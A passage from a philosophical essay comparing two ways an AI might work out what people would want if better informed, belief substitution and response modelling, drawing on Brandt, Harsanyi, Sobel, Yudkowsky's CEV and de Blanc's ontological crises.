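*Brandt's Instrumentalism* similarly argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, in which associations form and fade, with deliberation, in which a person thinks about reasons. On this view, cognitive psychotherapy can at best distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

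Vividness isn't necessarily a distortion. A smoker may know the statistics for years and take them seriously only after visiting a friend with lung cancer. Most of us would say that the visit helped the smoker appreciate something, while the dinner guest merely put themselves off their food. Yet a model that records only which thoughts went in and which desires came out can't distinguish the two cases. To treat them differently, response modelling needs a filter that admits only valid arguments, or at least only influences the person would accept as reasons.

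The simple form of belief substitution avoids Gibbard's objection. The guest's credence that people have innards is 1 both before and after dinner, and the formula has no term for how vividly anyone thinks about this. The objection still applies if the AI learns the guest's utilities by watching them push away their plate, because it might mistake passing disgust for a lasting dislike of company. It also applies if the AI inserts a correct belief into a model of the whole mind and keeps running the model, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2004, because the new belief could then affect the person's desires in any way that beliefs can, including through disgust.

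### Many ways to present the same facts

Velleman retells an example of Brandt's in which a Harvard professor is deciding whether to take a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that the same information can be presented in many ways, which can have different effects on what someone wants.

Suppose the professor needs to consider the climate and traffic in Los Angeles. He could read a table of monthly temperatures and average journey times, or he could watch a film of someone driving to work. Brandt's procedure favours the film because it is more vivid, but a film has to show a particular drive on a particular day. One film might show the sun on the ocean and another a long queue of cars. Both could be accurate, and the professor could know the same figures after watching either. If he would accept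 the job after one film and decline it after the other, there is no single answer to what he would want after vividly representing the facts.

Asking for a balanced film doesn't help much, because its maker would have to decide how many minutes of ocean footage balance a minute of traffic. That depends on how much each should matter to the professor, which is what the procedure was meant to determine. If he is shown both films, someone still has to choose which he sees first.

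An AI using response modelling could run its model of the professor with thousands of presentations. If he takes the job in nearly all of them, the objection has little force in his case. If he takes it in about half, his wish has what Yudkowsky calls spread, and the AI has learned that the facts alone don't determine his choice. Either result is useful, but both depend on which presentations the designer included.

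When belief substitution sets the professor's credences about the traffic, it doesn't matter how anyone describes the traffic to him. But to learn his utilities, such as how much he would mind a long drive, an AI may have to describe the drive to him, and his answer may depend on the description. So Velleman's objection applies to learning a person's values under belief substitution, but not to correcting their beliefs.

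### Lives that no one could compare

For a choice like the professor's, facts about climate and traffic may not be enough. He may also need to know what it would be like to live each life. Shemmer shows how this requirement grows. Someone who wants to take a strong drug may not know its long-term effects, so we ask what they would want if they were informed. They can't use information they don't understand, so we also assume the capacity to understand it. Even then, a person choosing between two films may need to know how each would affect them, which may require seeing both. For choices between whole lives, the adviser should therefore have experienced them all. Rosati describes this as lifting us out of our limited perspectives into an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective".

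Rosati and David Sobel doubt that any one mind could reach this perspective. Norlin explains that choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change your taste for the other. But a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" each develop or stifle the sensibilities a person would need to appreciate the other. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality of their own with which to prefer one.

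Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers two ways a single mind might gain the experience, which Gwern calls the serial model and the amnesia model. In the serial model, the professor lives the Los Angeles life, then the Harvard life, and remembers both. But if he remembers decades in California, he isn't living the life the real professor would have at Harvard. In the amnesia model, he forgets each life before the next one begins. Each life is then authentic, but he may judge them differently at different times, and someone must find a way to combine the judgments.

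Several replies are somewhat persuasive. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible. Gwern argues that Sobel's argument depends on the premise that the judge must never err. That standard would also rule out every moral theory, since an agent following any of them can make mistakes. Gwern also reports replies by Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa. Campbell's adviser compares lives in pairs and has to be accurate but doesn't have to be perfectly precise. Tupa thinks an adviser could know enough about a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

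The objection also applies only to theories that require full information. Norlin points out that a theory could instead require only what a person is capable of knowing. Brandt's theory already requires less than full information, since it includes only knowledge of "established facts" (Murphy 1999). Brandt also admitted that we cannot keep all the features of several options equally in mind. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he concluded that we should do our best and accept that we fall short of ideal rationality.

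These replies are enough for many ordinary decisions. A commenter on Gwern's post compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it "being beaten up by angry baboons", and easily says whose day was better. Gwern answers that solving an easy case doesn't show that one can solve them all. Both are right, because an AI can help Fred find a diamond without living his alternative lives, but working out what the hunter-gatherer Fred would want from a powerful AI is much closer to the cases that worry Sobel and Rosati.

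For the ownership argument, whether a perfect adviser is possible matters less than the fact that each improvement in what the model can understand or feel makes it less like the actual person. Murphy quotes Sobel on how the limits that idealisation removes shape our capacity to value things. Rosati, as Shemmer reports, thinks that a person could reject her informed self's advice because that self is "not really her". But Rosati isn't sure how much this matters, since we might accept the informed self's authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. An AI may be unable to give the professor all the relevant experience without enlarging his mind, and if it does enlarge his mind, it is no longer simply predicting his reactions.

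Belief substitution needs the professor's utility for each life he might choose, though it doesn't need a mind that has lived every one. If he has no settled view about a life he has never experienced, there may be no utility for the AI to combine with its correct credences. So both operations face this difficulty when a choice goes far beyond what a person knows how to value.

### The order of arguments

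In 2008 Marcello Herreshoff, commenting on Yudkowsky's posts about metaethics, objected that extrapolation might not be coherent even for one person. The order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, can affect which arguments they come to trust. Small initial differences could then grow into large differences in what they end up wanting.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has no such problem with a fixed body of evidence, because multiplying the likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result. Order matters when the weight people give an argument depends on what they already think. Suppose Fred begins with even odds and hears two independent arguments, one favouring box A by 16 to 1 and the other favouring box B by 256 to 1. Together they favour B by 16 to 1. But Fred takes only the fourth root of the ratio when an argument goes against his current opinion.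 If he hears the argument for A first, his odds on A rise to 16 to 1, and the much stronger argument for B then counts as only 4 to 1, so he ends with odds of 4 to 1 on A. If he hears the argument for B first, he ends with odds of 128 to 1 on B.

The obvious remedy is to tell Fred about order effects. A commenter replying to Herreshoff on LessWrong hypothesizes that the objection "dissolves" once the person knows about them. The commenter's reasoning is that an informed person would take these effects into account, and since most people don't want their values to depend on the order of arguments, they would keep reflecting until they found a stable set of values. This would appeal to a defender of response modelling because the correction comes from the person's own wish to think better, so the result remains theirs.

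How well this works depends on how fully Fred corrects himself. The table gives his final credence that the diamond is in box A if he ignores the warning, if he partly corrects himself by using the square root instead of the fourth root, and if he gives every argument its full weight.

| Fred's response to the warning | Hears the argument for A first | Hears the argument for B first |
|---|---|---|
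| No correction | 80% | 0.8% |
| Partial correction | 50% | 1.5% |
| Full correction | 6% | 6% |

The partial correction helps, but it still leaves Fred undecided in one case and nearly certain in the other. To correct himself fully, he has to know how large his bias is, not only that it exists. He also has to believe the warning. If he has already settled on box A, a warning that he underrates arguments for box B is itself an argument against his opinion, so he'll tend to underrate it too. An AI could warn him at the beginning, but then the designer has chosen the order in which he hears things.

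An experiment gives the reply some support. In *Mood-related persuasion depends on (mis)attributions*, Sinclair, Mark and Clore approached students in pleasant or unpleasant weather and had them listen to arguments, after drawing some students' attention to the weather as a source of their mood. The effect of mood on persuasion depended on what people thought had caused their mood. So making people aware of an irrelevant influence can change how it affects them. But weather is an easy influence to recognise, and the experiment was about mood, not order.

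Removing an influence may not improve someone's judgement, either. Sinclair and colleagues cite earlier research in which strong arguments persuaded people in sad moods but weak ones did not, while both kinds moderately persuaded people in happy moods. A student who blames the rain for their sad mood, and then pays less attention, might become a worse judge of arguments.

The reply is therefore more convincing for questions of fact than for questions of value. The third row of the table gives Fred a target, because the arguments about the boxes have a definite strength. Moral arguments usually don't have likelihood ratios. Someone who hears an argument for equality before an argument for liberty might weigh the two differently from someone who hears them in the reverse order. Both people might learn about this effect, dislike it, reflect for years and reach stable views, yet still disagree,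 because wanting one's values not to depend on order doesn't determine which values to keep.

An AI could run the model with the arguments in many different orders. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a large random sample would be enough to show whether the results agree. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should act where they agree and hold back where they don't. He had already accepted in 2004 that the hunter-gatherer Fred would probably write different AIs in different possible histories. Other defenders go further and say that they would be content with a random result from a careful process, since an answer that depends partly on luck may still be far better than paperclips. This is a fair defence of the outcome, but it gives less support to the ownership argument, because a wish that someone would have had only if they had heard two arguments in the other order is harder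 to call their own.

Belief substitution avoids order effects for the diamond, since the correct credence is the same whatever order the evidence arrives in. It avoids them for moral arguments only if there are correct moral beliefs that the AI could substitute for the person's own. In the LessWrong account, CEV seems to substitute beliefs about facts but predict responses to moral arguments. This removes the order effects that are easiest to correct and leaves the harder ones.

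## The case for putting correct beliefs in place of mistaken ones

The usual explanation of why an AI may disregard what Fred thinks about the boxes is that his opinion matters to him only as a way of getting the diamond, so acting on it when it is wrong doesn't help him. Belief substitution also gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, which is convenient but doesn't justify disregarding his opinion.

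### The argument from means and ends

The argument has three premises:

- People want certain outcomes for their own sake, and they want the means to those outcomes only because of what they believe.
- A flaw in how someone reasons is not one of their values.
- What an AI does for someone should depend only on that person's values and on the facts.

If all three are true, a flaw in Fred's reasoning should not affect which box he gets. The sluggish Fred asks for box A because he gives each scan too little weight, which isn't something he values doing. The last premise is easy to overlook, but it is needed because someone could accept the other two and still think that people's own judgement about means should count, even when it's poor.

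The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that we want money, success and love themselves, and wouldn't settle for the illusion of having them even if we could never tell the difference. Similarly, most people in Fred's position would want the helper to find the diamond. If Fred cared only about believing that he had it, the helper could satisfy him by handing him box A with the lid glued shut.

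In Harsanyi's main example, Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron thinks B is best and asks for it. B would do almost nothing for his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi says that Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A, because he would choose A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi describes informed preferences as a person's actual preferences "freed from the distorting effects of his factual errors", and thinks that ethics and welfare economics should be based on them.

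False beliefs can also affect what people want for its own sake. Suppose someone prefers one concert to another because they expect better music and hope to meet friends there. According to Harsanyi, their attitudes determine how much music and company matter to them, but which concert offers more of either is a question of fact. Someone can want to hear a concert purely for the music and be wrong about what the music is like, so correcting their beliefs can change their choice even when they don't want the concert as a means to something else.

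The premise that people want means only because of what they believe has exceptions, because means can become ends. Harsanyi calls this transmutation. An engineering student learns mathematics to do calculations and comes to find it interesting in itself. Suppose he chose a mathematics course because he wrongly thought engineers needed it. If the AI corrects this belief, the course loses its value as a means, but he is still interested in it. An AI that had recorded only his original reason would wrongly conclude that he no longer wanted the course.

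Harsanyi doesn't think every new end deserves respect, though. He says transmutation can also lead people to centre their lives on money, status or fitness, contrary to their informed preferences. The formula for belief substitution treats these ends the same way as the mathematician's, since it takes a person's utilities as given and changes only the credences.

Some flaws aren't values, yet correcting beliefs won't remove them. Harsanyi describes someone who had a bad teacher and years later resents a stranger with a similar face or accent, perhaps without ever realising why. This person may have no false belief about the stranger, so an AI could correct everything they believe and still find the resentment among their utilities. Even if flaws in reasoning should never shape what an AI does for people, belief substitution deals only with those that work through beliefs.

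### Harsanyi's true preferences

In work from the 1970s, Harsanyi drew a similar distinction between manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, and true preferences. A person's true preferences are those they would have under three conditions:

- They have all the relevant factual information.
- They always reason with the greatest possible care.
- They are in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice.

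The conditions correspond to three ways he thinks manifest preferences go wrong: false beliefs, careless logic and strong passing emotions. Only the information condition concerns facts. The other two would improve Fred's reasoning without telling him where the diamond is.

This matters if the only information is the result of two scans. If the sluggish Fred reasoned as carefully as possible, he would give both scans their full weight. His credence in box A would fall to 0.2 per cent and he would ask for box B, without anyone inserting a belief. The Fred who suspects forgery already reasons carefully, but his credence in A is still 91 per cent after two scans, so his true preference would be for box A. He gets box B only if "the diamond is in box B" counts as information he has.

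Harsanyi's treatment of Ron suggests that a correct belief counts as "information". Ron's informed preference is what he would want if he knew which medicine works, and Harsanyi doesn't ask whether a study would convince him. On this reading, true preferences combine belief substitution with better reasoning. If "information" means only evidence, they don't involve belief substitution.

Harsanyi would deny that any of this imposes someone else's wishes on Ron, because he held that a person's own wants are the final standard of what is good for them. In his view, if Ron wants something bad for him, that means it conflicts with something else he wants, in this case his recovery. Defenders of response modelling also claim to be faithful to the person, but they disagree with Harsanyi about whether that includes being faithful to Ron's opinion of the medicine.

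### When the AI is wrong

In LessWrong's account, CEV depends on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. Strictly speaking, this covers only true beliefs, because nobody can know something false. But an AI can't separate what it knows from what it only believes, so in practice it would insert every belief it was confident of, including the mistaken ones.

One defence is that the AI's beliefs would still be better than ours. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Principle of epistemic deference* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't address what happens when the AI does make one.

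Suppose the diamond is in box A and the AI's scanner is faulty. Each scan points to box B as strongly as before, and the AI is sure the diamond is in B. The three Freds all start with 95 per cent credence in A, which is now correct. The table shows what each Fred receives and his final credence in A under response modelling.

| | Belief substitution | Response modelling, one faulty scan | Response modelling, three faulty scans |
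|---|---|---|---|
| Fred using Bayes' rule | Empty box | Empty box (16%) | Empty box (0.002%) |
| Sluggish Fred | Empty box | Diamond (86%) | Empty box (38%) |
| Fred who suspects forgery | Empty box | Diamond (91%) | Diamond (91%) |

Belief substitution passes the AI's error to all three Freds at once, while response modelling passes it to two of them at different speeds and never to the one who suspects forgery. When the scanner doesn't work, the other two Freds' habits protect them, though the same habits would lose them a diamond if it did. This doesn't mean they reason well, but a group of people who react differently is harder to mislead all at once.

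On average, belief substitution could still do much better. Suppose the AI is wrong about 3 per cent of such questions, while people left to their own reactions are wrong about 20 per cent. If 100 people make independent errors, about 20 will get the wrong box on a typical question, and the chance that more than half will is less than one in a billion. With belief substitution, there is a 3 per cent chance that all 100 get it wrong. For most choices, the lower average error rate matters more. For an irreversible choice, however, a shared mistake could be much worse than many scattered ones.

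The comparison makes response modelling look somewhat better than it is, because real people read the same newspapers and learn from the same teachers, so their errors are not independent. The AI can also be wrong about what the evidence is and how people would react to it. If its model of Fred exaggerated his trust in scanners, the AI would give him the empty box too.

Belief substitution also makes a shared mistake harder to notice. Under CEV, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so agreement serves as a check on the AI. But if the AI gives everyone the same false belief, their wishes may agree because of it, and that agreement can't serve as a check because it comes from the AI's own opinion.

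It helps if the AI inserts its honest probabilities into Fred's beliefs. Suppose that box B holds either the diamond or a bomb, and that an explosion has a utility of −1,000 for Fred. At a credence of 97 per cent that the diamond is in B, that box is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3 to him, so the AI should choose A. If the AI were 99.99 per cent sure, box B would be worth 9.9 and the AI would choose it. This safeguard fails if the AI is overconfident, because it depends on the AI knowing how uncertain it should be.

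Yudkowsky proposes a general safety rule against trusting anything until you see that it works better than you do. People could apply this rule to the boxes by having the AI name a box a thousand times and looking inside to check. For the smoker, they could compare the AI's forecasts with death records. A good score on questions like these is evidence that the AI's method is sound, but it may not be strong evidence that the method works on questions whose answers people can't check.

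### Questions with no agreed answer

Many people's wishes depend on moral, religious or metaphysical beliefs. An AI that reasons by probability theory can always assign a probability to such a belief, but it is less clear what would make that probability correct.

Suppose two well-built AIs start with different priors, one giving a hypothesis a 10 per cent chance and the other 90 per cent. If the hypothesis concerns the mass of the electron, experiments might favour it by a million to one, and both AIs would then be more than 99.99 per cent sure of it. If it concerns a god who has never affected anything we can observe, the evidence is equally likely whether or not the god exists, so the AIs stay at 10 and 90 per cent. A designer who chose the prior would therefore in effect have chosen which religious belief to insert.

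Not every religious claim is like this. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. Yudkowsky treats the belief in such beings as a myth that Fred will outgrow, and expects Fred's wish to be free of hatred to grow stronger anyway. Few readers will object, because few believe in such beings, but many more would object if an AI treated their own religion this way.

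Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much can depend on such a correction. An AI might learn to predict people successfully, then predict that they don't want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. He says the attempt to carry out CEV should then fail early and harmlessly. Response modelling would detect this objection. But if the AI was confident that nobody has a soul and inserted that belief first, it might find no objection, because it would have used its own metaphysics to remove people's reason for refusing the procedure.

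For moral beliefs, the difficulty may be one of logic as well as evidence. On the theory of ethics presented alongside CEV on LessWrong, what is right for a person is what their extrapolated self would want. The AI would then have to run the extrapolation to find the correct moral beliefs, but it couldn't run it without first inserting those beliefs. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem with wisdom. An AI can't find out what wisdom is by asking what a wiser you would call wise, because it would first have to know what makes you wiser. It can start by asking how you would define wisdom if you knew more.

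A moral realist, who thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone wants, doesn't face this circularity. For the realist, a person can be wrong about slavery much as they can be wrong about the electron, so it would be strange to correct only the mistake about the electron. Yudkowsky tries to leave room for this view. He says the extrapolation will find any chain of moral logic that would convince everyone who listened with an open mind, but he doesn't expect it to find one. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, so people will have to settle these questions by making decisions.

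His offer to the realist is also incomplete, because a moral claim could be true without being convincing, just as the claim about the diamond is true but doesn't convince the Fred who suspects forgery. An AI that modelled people's responses would miss such a truth. It could be included by an AI that inserted moral beliefs, but only if the AI had found the truth itself, and people would have few ways to check whether it had.

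The argument from means and ends is therefore strongest for beliefs that people can test independently, such as Ron's belief about his medicine. For many moral and religious beliefs, the AI might insert an answer that another equally careful AI would reject.

### Overruling someone who has seen the evidence

Fred may have seen the scans, thought about them and still said box A. If the AI gives him box B anyway, this looks like paternalism, interfering with people against their will for their own good, even when the AI is right and anyone could check it.

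Yudkowsky warns human helpers not to override Fred's decision. He says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He notes that society makes exceptions, as when parents decide for their children, but calls these exceptions dangerous.

His reasons, that people extrapolate badly and like to meddle, are both about the helper's failings, not about any right of Fred's to decide for himself. He can therefore exempt the AI, because neither reason would apply to it if it could predict Fred accurately and had no urge to meddle.

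But people with an urge to meddle might still build the AI. The politician could commission one, choose what it treats as correct, and announce that an impartial machine had overruled Fred. Even if the AI were accurate and impartial, Fred might object that the choice was his to make. Yudkowsky's warning doesn't cover that objection, so showing that the AI is exempt from the warning doesn't answer it.

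Yudkowsky gives another reason for the exemption. A genie might try to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grant it when Fred indignantly tells it to stop arguing and follow orders. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred this genie would help him, and sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". This argument is convincing when the wish would kill someone who doesn't want to die and the helper has supplied the power to grant it, but less convincing when Fred would lose only a diamond. The smoker's case falls in between, since cigarettes kill slowly and the smoker can buy them without an AI's help.

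A defender of belief substitution can reply that it is a mild form of paternalism, because it changes people's means but respects their ends. Harsanyi tells how Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness, saying he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Belief substitution would leave his decision alone, even if a doctor thought it terrible, because Freud knew what the drugs would do. Harsanyi agrees that we should accept the considered judgement of patients in such pain.

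The reply only partly solves the problem. Ordinary meddlers often replace someone's priorities with their own, and an AI that corrected only factual beliefs would not do this. But many meddlers sincerely believe they are only correcting facts. Someone who overrules a patient may say the patient doesn't understand how bad the pain will get. This is a factual claim, but it can be very hard for an outsider to judge whether it is true.

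An AI can also act on a correct belief without making the person accept it. Yudkowsky says that CEV would have no moral authority and that nobody would be obliged to change their opinions to match it. He fears that an AI would do harm if it argued with humanity or even displayed its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. Fred could therefore go on believing that the diamond is in box A. This avoids interfering with his beliefs, but it gives him no explanation and no chance to spot an error in the AI's reasoning.

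A compromise would be to let people use the AI's conclusions without being bound by them. *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) discusses the worry that AI could weaken phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Instead of deference, it proposes "epistemic heed", which means that people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's output whenever possible. A helper following this advice would tell Fred that the AI is confident of box B and then let him choose. The Fred who suspects forgery would probably treat the message as another forged scan and still ask for box A. He would keep his practice in making decisions but lose the diamond.

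Yudkowsky wants the overruling to be temporary. He says that once people know enough and are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, their direct votes could settle what the AI does. This would work for the sluggish Fred, who could learn to read scans properly. But the other Fred already follows Bayes' rule perfectly. If he never stops being suspicious, his decisions about the boxes may never match the volition that belief substitution assigns him, and the AI would keep overruling him.

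### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the answer

People who disagree about the facts will also disagree about which beliefs an AI should insert. LessWrong suggests that they could agree on a method instead. In its example, two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, can both accept letting an AI work out the mass of the electron because each expects it to confirm his own figure. LessWrong adds that agreeing is easier before the AI has an answer, or if it never tells them the answer.

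Yudkowsky supports the same idea with a harder example. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of ruining the future of Islam. One asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it, but he would never take that advice. So they look for advice he could accept that would still correct his deepest errors. If they find any, they should follow it themselves, since he would want them to.

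Yudkowsky applies the same test to himself. He thinks the programmers would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and thought faster, rather than trust his present self. They would fear that even this Eliezer might keep his mistakes, so they would ask him to include the whole world. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to come to accept Islam, as they expect would happen. Each side accepts the method because it would want the other side to use it.

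The agreement seems to depend on each side expecting to win. This is harmless in the electron case. If Nannikan trusts the method and is 90 per cent sure of his figure, he should be about 90 per cent sure that the AI will confirm it. If the AI announces Millikan's figure instead, he learns that he was mistaken, but he loses nothing he cared about, because he wanted the AI to have the true mass.

Someone who doesn't trust the method can expect the AI to reject their belief and still think they are right. A believer might say that an AI that prefers simple hypotheses is biased against God from the start. When it says that God does not exist, the believer will conclude that the bias produced that answer. The Fred who suspects forgery reasons the same way. Agreement on a method is therefore least reliable for the people whose beliefs the AI would most often have to overrule.

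The programmers' choice between belief substitution and response modelling probably depends on what they expect the AI to find. If they expect it to confirm Islam, belief substitution is attractive because it doesn't require stubborn unbelievers to be convinced. If they expect it to reject Islam, they have a reason to prefer response modelling, which at least takes into account believers' resistance to the AI's conclusion. An atheist who fears the AI will conclude that God exists has the same reason to prefer response modelling. Rivals who agree that the AI should ask what people would want "if they knew more" may therefore still disagree about which method it should use.

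Yudkowsky doubts that the agreement would last once people saw the results. He considers a Last Judge, a person who sees the outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. He would want the al-Qaeda programmers to put safeguards around this step, so that they don't discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and feel tempted to meddle. LessWrong describes the same temptation among ancient Greeks, who look at the result of their CEV and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in combat. But if they don't look, a design fault could turn their world into paperclips.

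Keeping the answer secret may not help, because people can guess it. A believer who notices that most of the AI's builders are atheists can worry about the output without seeing it. And an agreement that lasts only while one party is mistaken about what it will get is a poor basis for claiming that party consented.

People who expect to lose could also be protected in other ways. CEV gives extra weight to strong wishes, so in LessWrong's example, a vegan minority could protect animals as long as most people don't badly want to hurt them. The page also considers what should happen if nine-tenths of humanity turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would happily keep artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if they had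 unchecked power. After a second veto, the AI would shut down safely.

The veto amounts to an admission that the group designing the system would not accept every result the method might produce. Al-Qaeda's programmers could reasonably ask for a veto as well. The veto also wouldn't protect anyone's beliefs, because the AI would take the vote from extrapolated contributors who already knew everything it knew. The vegans' protection has the same limit. If they object to fishing because they believe fish feel pain, and the AI is confident that fish don't, it would find that they no longer object once they have correct beliefs, so the majority would never have to outvote them.

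## Whether beliefs can be separated from values

Belief substitution keeps Fred's values and replaces his beliefs, so the AI has to tell the two apart. They seem easy to separate in the example of the diamond and two boxes, but they are harder to separate in most of what people care about. Some critics of CEV doubt that there is a distinction between them at all.

### Loynd's objection

The doubt comes up in the comments on Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, an early LessWrong post. One commenter quotes an argument that Ricky Loynd made in June 2007, in a thread about CEV on the blog of the institute now called MIRI. Loynd presented it as a summary of a point he shared with another commenter, Roko.

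Loynd thinks the motive for extrapolation is reasonable, but says extrapolation depends on the AI being able to tell goals from beliefs. When he analyzes human goals, he finds more beliefs and expectations underneath, and beneath those only biological drives, which animals have too. He argues that when someone dies, we mourn their memories, hopes and beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than their mix of drives, which an identical twin may still carry. He concludes that an AI that models people while substituting its own beliefs and anticipations has "discarded all that we value in each other", unless someone defines precisely which beliefs it replaces. He adds that toy examples where it is easy to imagine separating goals from beliefs don't show that anyone can do so in general. This objection applies to Fred's diamond, which is a toy example.

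Loynd treats replacing beliefs as if it meant removing them. A father who saves for his daughter's education believes that he has a daughter, that she wants to study and that study costs money. If these beliefs are true, an AI that inserts correct beliefs leaves his wish unchanged. Only wishes that rest on false beliefs are at risk. The replacement also happens only inside the AI's calculation, so the people we love would keep their memories and mistaken beliefs. But Loynd is right about wishes that depend deeply on a false belief, and about beliefs that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, since the AI has nothing obviously correct to insert.

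De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about finding the line. He quotes David Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no further reason for hating pain. De Font-Reaulx turns this chain into a formula for the value of any outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

Here r(o) is the value the person places on the outcome o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the value of o as a means to some further outcome, calculated from the person's beliefs as in Miriam's case. If people's minds work like this, belief substitution is straightforward, because the AI keeps every r and recalculates every Impact. The r terms do not have to be biological drives, since a person can value a friend being alive or a theorem having a proof for its own sake.

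However, the formula doesn't include a method for finding the r terms. A commenter under *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* points out that people may not know which of their values are ends and which are means.

Commenters replying to Loynd's argument under Wei Dai's post concede some of it. One thinks CEV works only to the extent that a person's beliefs and desires are separate. His example is the creator of the Time Cube website, who taught that each day is really four days at once. The commenter says that probably not much of this man would be left without his delusions, and that there is no single correct way to extrapolate him. Another warns that this is a common-sense guess about the output of a process that nobody yet has the concepts to specify. A third suggests that the AI might first have to tell people how much it needs to disentangle, then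 talk with them. That would be a sensible way to treat the Time Cube creator, but it is closer to response modelling than to replacing his beliefs.

One reply is that we shouldn't expect to find a boundary between beliefs and desires in people, just as we shouldn't expect a whole car to have a single yield strength. On this view, if anyone ever makes the boundary precise, it will be as part of the procedure that turns a person into a smarter and better version of themselves. Another reply is that there may be no single procedure, and that extrapolation could be more like medicine, with its many separate treatments, than like wing design. In either case, the designer of the procedure decides where the boundary lies, and two designers could place it differently for the same person.

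The agent in Wei Dai's post shows how much this could matter. It has a hidden part, the "master", which wants health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the "slave", controls what the agent does and wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master makes it want. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory to gain status as a mathematician, and the slave would then honestly claim to love mathematics for its own sake.

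Suppose number theory in fact brings very little status. If an AI treats the agent as a whole, the love of mathematics is a means to status based on a mistaken belief, and correcting the belief removes that love. If the AI counts only the slave's values, mathematics is an end and survives any correction. Wei Dai also considers a compromise between the two parts, but says he doesn't really understand the rationale for it. He dislikes counting only the slave's values because they change with circumstances, so the result would depend on when the AI examined them. One commenter answers that we are the slave and we are designing the AI, so whatever we choose will amount to extracting our own preferences.

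### Anticipations, professions and identity

Loynd mentions beliefs and anticipations together, but the case for correcting a belief depends on what the belief does for the person.

Some beliefs are anticipations, which determine what someone expects to experience. For example, Fred expects to see a diamond when he lifts the lid of box A. They guide action, and experience can prove them wrong, so they are the best candidates for replacement. A commenter under Wei Dai's post proposes replacing them in a mind that has a separate part for making predictions. The AI would "clamp the predictive module down to the truth" and leave everything else alone.

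Other beliefs exist mainly as things people say. A football supporter might insist that his village team will win the league, and then bet money on its rivals. An AI that assumed he believed what he said would have to explain the bet, perhaps by concluding that he wants to lose money. If the AI inferred his beliefs from the bet instead, it would find nothing to correct, since he already expects the right result. He enjoys expressing his loyalty to the team. His claim is phrased as a belief but works more like a value, and correcting it would spoil that enjoyment without improving any of his decisions. The distinction is less clear for a parent who says that prayer will heal a sick child and also calls an ambulance, because the parent may half expect the prayer to work.

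A third group of beliefs is part of who someone is. Suppose Ruth believes that her family descends from a persecuted minority. She has learned its language, married within its community and given her children its names. Then archive records show that her great-grandfather invented the story. Her belief is factually wrong, and a DNA test could confirm that, so by the standard for anticipations the AI should correct it.

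But a large part of Ruth's life depends on this belief. Some of the wishes that grew out of it have probably become ends in themselves, as mathematics did for Harsanyi's engineering student. Others may disappear when she hears the news. She might decide that people belong to a community if they live in it, or she might feel like an impostor at every festival. To work out what she wants given correct beliefs, the AI needs to know how much she values belonging to a community her ancestors were not part of. Loynd's objection is most convincing here, because she has never considered this and there may be no such value in her mind for the AI to find.

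### Values about things that do not exist

Some values are about the thing the person is mistaken about. Agnes wants to do God's will, but in this example there is no God. (A believer can substitute the god of a religion they reject.) She values going to church at 10 if God exists and wants her there and at 0 otherwise, and she values a morning in bed at 1. Her credence that God exists and wants her there is 0.9, so church has an expected value of 9 for her, and she goes.

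In its simplest form, belief substitution drops the value. At a credence of zero, church is worth nothing and Agnes should stay in bed. If the AI is slightly unsure and inserts a credence of 0.01, church is worth 0.1 and she should still stay in bed. The formula treats her as it would treat Fred if neither box had a diamond in it. Fred would go home without minding much. But Agnes may have organised her whole life around this one aim, and if she cared about nothing else, a credence of zero would leave the AI no reason to do one thing for her rather than another.

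The AI could instead translate the value into terms that do refer to something. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a formal method designed for machines. In the paper, an agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict the world, and its utility function assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects.

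His solution is to look for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. Each new state then gets the utility of the old state that it maps to:

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s)).

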